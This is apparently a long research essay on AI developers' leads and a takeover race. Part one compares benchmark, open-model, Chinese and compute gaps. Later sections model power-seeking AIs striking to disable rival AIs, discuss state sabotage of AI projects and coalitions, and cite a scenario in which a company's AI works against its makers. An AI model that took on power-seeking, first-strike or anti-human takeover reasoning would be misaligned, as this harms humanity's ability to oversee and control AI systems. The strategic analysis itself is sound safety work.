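An overall score can hide a large gap in the abilities that matter most. Epoch tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees' work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the index.

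Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks also require a model to find out what the job involves and use the right tools. This result fits Mowshowitz's view that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

The 17-point gap is hard to convert into months. Anthropic seems to have gained that much with one new model, so OpenAI might close the gap with its next one. Neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, and the set of tasks is small.

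OpenAI has the larger lead on other tests. In a simulation where language models controlled a humanoid robot, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored 46.1 and 29.1, so each company improved by more in one or two releases than the 13.5 points that separate them now.

Two developers with equally good models could also differ greatly in how many copies they can afford to run, because one model may cost much less to run than the other. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. If that is right, the same budget would pay for 20 times as many tasks with Astra. The comparison favors Astra, though, because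 OpenAI ran Fable at its most expensive setting. Prices also include profit, so they don't show exactly what each developer spends on computing.

### Open-weight models and China

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, so the gap between these models and the best closed ones shows how far the leaders are ahead of what everyone has. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the gap at 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. Epoch AI had found a gap of about 7 points in October 2025.

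*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a similar result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

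| Measured by | When | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general gap may be larger than it looks, since Epoch has some evidence that open-model developers tune more aggressively to benchmarks. AISI also warned that the narrower gap it measured doesn't predict future gaps. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

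Most of the best open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed, so the gap between China and the United States differs from the gap between open and closed models. American developers made every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 onward. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

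Measures differ on how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, trails the leading American models. By Moonshot's figures, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was about a month and a half behind the American leaders. But scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on Epoch's scale, putting it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

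The choice of index changed the forecast as well as the gap. If scaling01's fitted trends continued, Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on Epoch's. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is, while more than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems.

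The gap was longer when measured by how long Moonshot would take to catch up. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, would score 161, which is 5.5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot gains about 14 points a year, so it would need nearly five months to close that gap and would reach 161 in December, eight months after Anthropic. scaling01's fitted trend puts the lag at 8.6 months, and a trend for China as a whole puts it at 11 months.

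A small coding test from November gives a rough idea of how well a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performs. VentureBeat put five kinds of bug into one of its own programs and gave each model three attempts at each. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of the 15 attempts and Kimi in 5, according to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*. Fable's attempts cost about $89 in total and Kimi's about $10, which is about $9 per success for Fable and $2 for Kimi. None of the models solved the hardest problem, in which two bugs hid each other. Running a cheaper model more times doesn't help if it can't do the task at all.

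### What developers keep to themselves

All these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. When Anthropic held back Mythos, its staff had access to a version starting February 24, 2026, and selected partners got one on April 7. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only on June 9. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the American government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5 three days later, after someone found a way around its safeguards.

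If the February version was as good as the April one, Anthropic's staff were using a model that would have scored about 161 when the best public model in Epoch's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. At 14 points a year, that lead over public models is almost four months of progress. We don't know what OpenAI and Google had internally in February, so Anthropic's lead over them could have been larger, smaller or nonexistent.

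Developers are especially likely to hold back the abilities that could matter most for domination. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Rankings of publicly available models are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead in finding such flaws.

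A recent disclosure suggests that the two best-known developers' unreleased models are also close in capability. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that in "recent months" their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Flaws in the mathematics behind such systems are hard to find, so it would be a surprising coincidence for both companies to find them at about the same time if one were years ahead in this area.

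A lead of a few months would be much less surprising. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so we don't know who was first or by how much. We also don't know whether they found the same weaknesses, or how much their researchers helped the models. One company might have needed a week of computing and the other three months. The statement also covers only two companies and one subject. It is evidence against a very large private lead in cryptography, but it doesn't show whether one company is a few months ahead in AI research.

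### Who has the chips

Computing power is easier to estimate from outside, because data centres need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers had at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
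| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for Anthropic's shortfall in under three months and SpaceXAI's in about seven. Anthropic started 2026 with less computing power than OpenAI but still competed for first place during the year, so differences of this size are evidently not decisive.

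No developer has anything like a monopoly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. This could change quickly. If the two largest users had 20% between them and grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, their share would be

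20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

after five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and expects chip production to limit such growth eventually. If it happened, other developers would have few chips left to catch up with, but two companies would still be competing with each other. Epoch's data for November show Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the smaller of the two has been catching up.

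A developer could have the best model and still depend on a competitor for the computers to run it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceXAI.

Epoch's list doesn't yet include Chinese developers, which have less money and face American restrictions on buying advanced chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government got 25% of the revenue. *AI Roundup 148* describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the chips China could buy until then, but significantly behind the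 ones American companies were using.

Chinese developers have so far done well with little computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, just under GPT-5's 150. If general progress in algorithms cuts the computing needed sixfold each year, it would explain only about a 2.3-fold saving over that period. Moonshot may have had unusually efficient methods or learned from other companies' models, but Epoch also calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

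The restrictions could still widen the gap. If American developers' computing power tripled each year while Chinese developers' only doubled, the Americans' advantage would grow to 3.4 times its starting size in three years. Rules that also covered chips rented abroad would hurt Chinese developers more than rules that covered only sales. China's own chips may not fill the shortage soon. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but finds that export controls limit its most important ways of doing so.

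A shortage of chips matters even if the models are equally good. As scaling01 points out, in a conflict it would make a difference whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older, slower ones, because its chips determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast. A country that is five months behind and has only a fifth as many copies doing its AI research could find it much harder to catch up than if it had as many copies as the leader.

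### From today's gaps to a takeoff

If takeoff started now, the leader would probably be weeks or a few months ahead of its closest American rivals, and perhaps five months to a year ahead of China. These leads are small by the standard of Kokotajlo's 30-year comparison. A seven-week lead would be equivalent to 30 years in the industrial era only if progress were more than 200 times faster than it was then, and a seven-month lead only if it were about 50 times faster. This is evidence against the view that one developer will be far ahead when takeoff begins, unless that developer has hidden a lead much larger than the one Anthropic had with Mythos.

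The same data are much weaker evidence about future gaps. Developers have generally stayed close while people did most of the research, moved between companies and could study each other's products. Even under those conditions, GPT-4 led for a year. None of these measurements cover a leader that automates its research first and keeps the results to itself.

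## A model of attack, defence and delay

A leader has to use its head start before its rivals can protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this as a race between an attack and a defence, so the outcome depends on how a few lengths of time compare. The paper appears to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, lists a journal for another paper by the pair but none for this one.

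### Four times and one condition

The model has two AIs that can plan and want power. The leader tries to disable the follower permanently, and the follower tries to protect itself first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" in a narrower sense than usual. It starts when an AI comes into existence and ends when the AI is acting on its own and can attack or defend, which may be well before it is superintelligent. They then define four times:

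- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, and is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the follower starts its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If we start counting when the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can strike at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

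TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the lag is 20 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 15. The follower is ready 35 days after the leader finishes takeoff, which is five days too late. If a defence took only 5 days, the follower would be ready on day 25 and survive.

"Unipolar" here means only that one AI has disabled its rival AIs, since the model contains no governments or armies.

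Takeoff time cancels only because both AIs take equally long. If the leader's takeoff lasts TT₁ and the follower's lasts TT₂, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

In the example above, a follower that copied the leader's methods and finished takeoff 10 days faster would be ready on day 25 and would survive. When takeoff times are equal, they cancel out, so takeoff speed matters only if it changes the lag, the attack time or the defence time. It could easily change all three.

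Rearranging the condition makes this easier to see:

AT − DT < LT

The leader wins unless an attack takes longer than a defence by more than the lag. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The difference is 50, less than the lag, so the leader barely wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer, they take 150 and 75. The difference is now 75, more than the lag, so the follower survives.

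If better AI makes both attack and defence ten times faster, the difference between them falls from 50 to 5, and a lag of 6 would be enough. Faster AI therefore favours the leader if the lag stays the same. If the lag also becomes ten times shorter, as it could when most progress is shared, the result doesn't change.

### Two ways to get a probability

Nobody knows any of these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways of turning guesses about them into a probability. One is to rank the three times by length. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower has finished takeoff. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins even with no lag. The result is in doubt only when the attack time is the longest of the three.

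The example is for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack.

| Order, longest first | Result | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Leader wins | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Leader wins | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Leader wins | 0.01 |
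| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the four orderings in which the leader is sure to win add up to 0.92. In the other orderings, which have a total probability of 0.08, the leader may or may not win, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is between 0.92 and 1.

The other method gives each time a normal distribution, or bell curve. In one example the mean lag is 15, the mean attack time 30 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This margin also has a normal distribution, with

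mean = 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

standard deviation = √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.36

Zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a unipolar outcome is therefore about 0.3%, the chance that a normal variable is at least that far above its mean.

The two results differ so much because the examples assume different times. The 0.92 comes from a lag much longer than an attack, and the 0.003 from an attack twice as long as the lag. In another example, which uses normal distributions, mean times of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence give a probability of almost 1. Ranking the times in the 0.003 example would also give a minimum close to zero, because the attack time is almost certainly the longest.

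Ranking the three times can still be misleading, because it gives only a minimum for the leader's chance of winning. Suppose the lag and the defence time both average 20, the attack time averages 30, and all three have a standard deviation of 3. The attack time is nearly always the longest, so the minimum is below 2%. But the lag and defence time together average 40, which is 10 more than the attack time, so the leader's actual chance of winning is about 97%.

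The figure of 0.003 also depends on small standard deviations. Nobody has timed an attack of this kind, so expecting it to take 30 days with a standard deviation of 3 is very confident. With the same means but standard deviations of 10 days for the attack and 5 for the lag, the probability rises to about 0.14.

The leading American developers now seem to be weeks or a few months apart. If a seven-week lag lasted into takeoff, the leader would win unless an attack took at least seven weeks longer than a defence. People who think hacking would be enough to disable a rival may doubt that an attack would take that much longer, while those who think the leader would first have to build factories and weapons will expect it to take years. The model's outcome depends heavily on which group is right, but the model doesn't settle that.

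### AIs that weigh the risks

In the simple model the leader always attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose whatever has the highest expected value. Call the leader's value for a successful attack V, for a failed attack F and for not attacking N. If it thinks an attack would succeed with probability p, it attacks when

pV + (1 − p)F > N

or equivalently when

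p > (N − F) / (V − F)

If V is 100, N is 20 and F is 0, the leader attacks when it sees more than a 20% chance of success. If failure would bring severe retaliation, so that F is −180, it needs a chance of more than about 71%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure would be very bad for it, because a surviving rival could get in its way or overtake it. They expect the follower to defend almost always, since permanent defeat would be much worse than the effort of defending. The prediction of attack depends on the leader wanting a lot more than it can get by sharing the world. An AI with modest aims might value victory at 25, peace at 20 and failure at 0. It would then attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 80%.

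The follower might also strike first. Its attack is ready at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence at TT + DT, so the follower's attack succeeds if

LT + AT < DT

and the leader hasn't already attacked. With a lag of 10 days, an attack time of 20 and a defence time of 40, the follower can strike 30 days after the leader finishes takeoff, when the leader's defence is still 10 days from ready. But the leader could have struck on day 20. The follower gets its opportunity only if the leader holds back.

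Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this possibility changes little. A follower that prepares an attack has no defence if the leader strikes first, so it will usually prefer to defend. They also think the leader has little reason to defend, because they rate a failed attack as roughly equal to a successful defence. That seems to overrate a failed attack, because a leader that has spent its time preparing one has no defence either, and a rival that survives may hit back.

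An AI may also not know whether it is ahead. Suppose an attack takes four months and a defence three, and the AI knows that the gap is six months but gives itself only a 50% chance of being the leader. If it is ahead, its attack succeeds, because 4 is less than 3 + 6. If it is behind, its attack fails, because 4 is not less than 3 − 6. An AI that knew it was ahead would be certain to succeed, but this one has only a 50% chance and risks being caught without a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about position makes AIs more likely to defend. Today's developers face similar uncertainty because they can't see each other's unreleased models.

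This conclusion depends on having a reliable defence. Without one, an AI that fears coming second has a reason to strike immediately. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Several rivals

With more than two AIs, the leader has to beat every rival before it can dominate. If it has the same chance p of beating each of n rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is pⁿ.

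| Chance against each rival | 1 rival | 2 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

A leader that is very likely to beat any one rival can therefore still be unlikely to beat them all. Rivals also differ in how far behind they are, and the closest one has the best chance of getting its defence ready in time.

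More rivals may also make each attack slower, because the leader has to divide its resources. Suppose that every rival lags by 5 days and needs 20 days to prepare a defence, so all of them are safe from day 25. A leader that needs 10 days per attack and attacks one rival at a time will disable the first on day 10 and the second on day 20, but could not disable the third until day 30, which is too late. With enough chips, the leader could run more copies of itself and attack all its rivals at once.

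Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. If the rivals all use the same software, the leader might be able to disable them all by exploiting a single flaw, and its chance of beating ten would be close to its chance of beating one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it would help if AIs had different weaknesses, though they note that a varied population might be harder to align.

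### Cyber attack and defence in 2026

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect a defence to take longer than an attack, mainly because cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. They also cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's argument that the advantage may pass to defenders as both sides invest more.

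A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share s of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is s(1 − s). The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

1 − (1 − s(1 − s))^100

If both sides find 1% of the flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed is 63%. It rises to almost 100% if both find half, then falls to 63% at 99% and below 10% at 99.9%. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore help attackers for a long time before it helps defenders. If both sides use similar models, however, they may find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

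Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and shows that attackers can get ahead if defenders speed up only one of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the advantage defenders gain by investing heavily doesn't protect companies that don't invest.

The best evidence in defenders' favour comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese firms that couldn't use the model. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their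 flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

Much of that fall could reflect the larger number of disclosures, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Still, it is good news for defenders that publishing so many more flaws didn't lead to more attacks. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

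A fix protects people only once they install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch flaws that attackers have exploited is 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*.

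With an attack time of 1 day and a defence time of 87 days, the attacker wins easily even without a lag. But both figures cover only flaws that attackers used. In Mosk's data, attackers are known to have exploited less than 3% of the flaws that vendors published between January 2024 and March 2026.

Defence is often slow because it depends on people. Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt does it little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. When AI agents broke into a Dutch security institute in September 2026, defenders detected them within 19 minutes but took 19 hours to start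 responding, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Even so, Martin notes that nobody had yet seen cyberattacks rise as sharply as the number of patches had.

Attack and defence look more balanced in contests between AI agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests in which defenders patched 54% of the flaws and attackers got in through 28%. The difference was no longer statistically significant once defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides were equal.

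The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says it depends partly on who has access to which models. Access matters a lot for takeoff because a leader that wanted to dominate would keep its best model for itself, whereas Glasswing gave defenders the best model first. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) simulates a case like the leader's, and finds that successful attacks increase disproportionately when only the attackers use AI.

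### Attacks that fail and rivals that recover

In their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as something that always succeeds against an undefended rival. Real attacks often succeed only in part. After a security advisory in August 2026, an attacker used automated tools to break into print-management software at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker reached the first real victim less than four hours after setting up the tools, but gained full administrative control at only 12 of the organisations (3%).

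AI models show the same weakness in tests. When AISI had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Mosk. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 models tested by the security company Horizon3 fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Superintelligent attackers would presumably be much harder to fool, but they would also face much harder targets.

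Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing certain success with a formula from the economics of conflict. If the leader has capability C₁ and the follower C₂, the leader wins with probability

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where m sets how much an advantage counts. Take m = 1 and a six-month lead. The leader wins about 59% of the time if capability doubles every year (a ratio of 1.4), and about 98% of the time if it doubles every month (a ratio of 64). Takeoff speed matters again, even though the lag is the same, and the authors accept that their result about takeoff time depends on certain success.

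The model also has only one round, after which a surviving follower is safe for good. In practice, developers keep changing their software and introducing new flaws. An attacker with a 5% chance of success each month would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in two years, if the attempts were independent. But the defender could use those two years to catch up, repair the damage and retaliate.

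Repeated contact can also make AIs less willing to fight. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes games in which language models could attack each other over several rounds. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, and both sides were more likely to attack at the same time. Letting them communicate made simultaneous attacks less common. A known last round removes the fear of later punishment, so a one-round model of conflict may overestimate how readily AIs would fight. But an attack that permanently disabled a rival would also remove the fear of later punishment by that rival.

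Cyber conflict is a doubtful model for such an attack in any case. Shutting down an AI's servers doesn't destroy it if its owner has a copy of the weights on a disconnected drive and can find more chips. To keep it from coming back, the leader would need lasting control over data centres and the people who run them. It might use physical weapons for this, but Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well. An AI that had disabled every rival AI might still have to win such a war against humanity.

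## What rivals can do about a leader

In the attack model, the follower's main task is to have a defence ready in time. Governments and companies that saw a rival pulling ahead could act much earlier, by sabotaging its project, combining their own projects or trying to make a deal.

### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable a rival's AI project rather than let it win. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the state kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy, so they have a reason to stop it either way.

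Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks that become more open as they escalate. Spies read a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing and nobody is sure why. If that doesn't work, a state could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think a leader would find it very hard to protect itself. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

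Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on striking first, before a project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States, China and Russia could all retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

States also have to detect a project in time to sabotage it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they could. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that it is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms run there.

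Hendrycks and colleagues want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on their successors. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving states too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years.

A lot depends on who is right. Suppose that a rival's spies have a 10% chance each week of discovering a recursion, and that the rival then needs four weeks to decide and act. If the recursion takes T weeks to produce superintelligence, and T is at least four, the chance of acting in time is

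1 − 0.9^(T − 4)

That is zero for a four-week recursion, 34% for eight weeks and 90% for six months.

A recursion may also have no clear beginning. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work. A rival that saw this share rise to 50%, 80% and then 95% would have to decide which level justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit is. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company could easily hide or dispute how much of its research AI leads.

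Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and rivals have a chance q of stopping it. Trying is worth

100(1 − q) − 5

and giving up is worth nothing, so the state should try unless q is above 95%. If sabotage also brought other losses worth 100, it should give up once q passed 47.5%. The threat is therefore much stronger if it includes serious harm beyond the project itself, but that also makes war more likely.

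Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could help even if it doesn't deter a determined rival, because mild attacks would show that worse ones might follow, encourage safer research methods and force the rival to spend money on protection. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney object that states may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an anonymous attack still stops the project, so a developer has reason to fear it.

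Sabotage is a good answer to a leader if one attack is enough. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, enforcement by force has to assume that states can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there prevents smarter-than-human AI. If a developer can restart from a hidden copy of its work, sabotage only delays the developer.

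Sabotage could even help the leader. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and others, developers slow down to make their AI safer, and American and Chinese projects hack each other. American attacks, and the precautions they force on China, slow Chinese progress by 25% and later by 40%. The American project has five times as much computing power and is slowed less.

### Coalitions

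Rival companies in one country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, but they can merge. Followers could pool their work whenever someone pulled ahead. Kokotajlo argues that this would not rule out domination, because the coalition would itself be a project that could take a decisive lead.

He is clearly right that a coalition could lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than any other single developer, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had slightly more than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 1.6 times as much.

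Pooling ideas might help less, because the followers may have many of the same ideas. Suppose the leader has 500 private ideas and each of two followers has 300. If the followers have no ideas in common, together they have 600 and overtake the leader, but if they have 200 in common, together they have only 400. Developers often find or copy the same methods, so the overlap could be large.

They would also have to merge quickly. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, describes a closer race in which the leading company, OpenBrain, starts 2027 a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The two followers discuss a merger that summer and complete it in October, after a leaked memo suggests that OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is working against its makers. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company, which uses Elaris's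 model, Elara-3.

After the merger, they still need the government's help to get ahead. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, then uses emergency powers to sell most of the company's computing power to Elaris. In *AI 2027*, the government instead ends the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. A powerful government can thus choose which company leads, and may well choose the current leader.

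Kokotajlo's reply is convincing for a full merger, where one organisation controls all the chips and models, but less so for an alliance whose members each keep their own. The United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945 and were soon enemies. An alliance of AI developers could likewise stop a leader and leave several powers that still keep one another in check.

### Why rational parties sometimes fight

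Fighting is expensive, so a leader and its rivals should often be able to find a deal that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail. He imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each of them. Any division that gives both sides more than $30 is better than war. In general, if A would win with probability p, and the total at stake is worth 1, both prefer a deal that gives A a share between

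p − c_A and p + c_B

where c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each state has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a motive to hide or exaggerate it. If both states are sure they will win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them, and if Japan had explained its plans to convince them, the plans would have been less likely to work.

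The other reason is that a state may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep a deal. Suppose two states will divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. This year each has a 50% chance of winning, so for the follower, war now is worth

0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480

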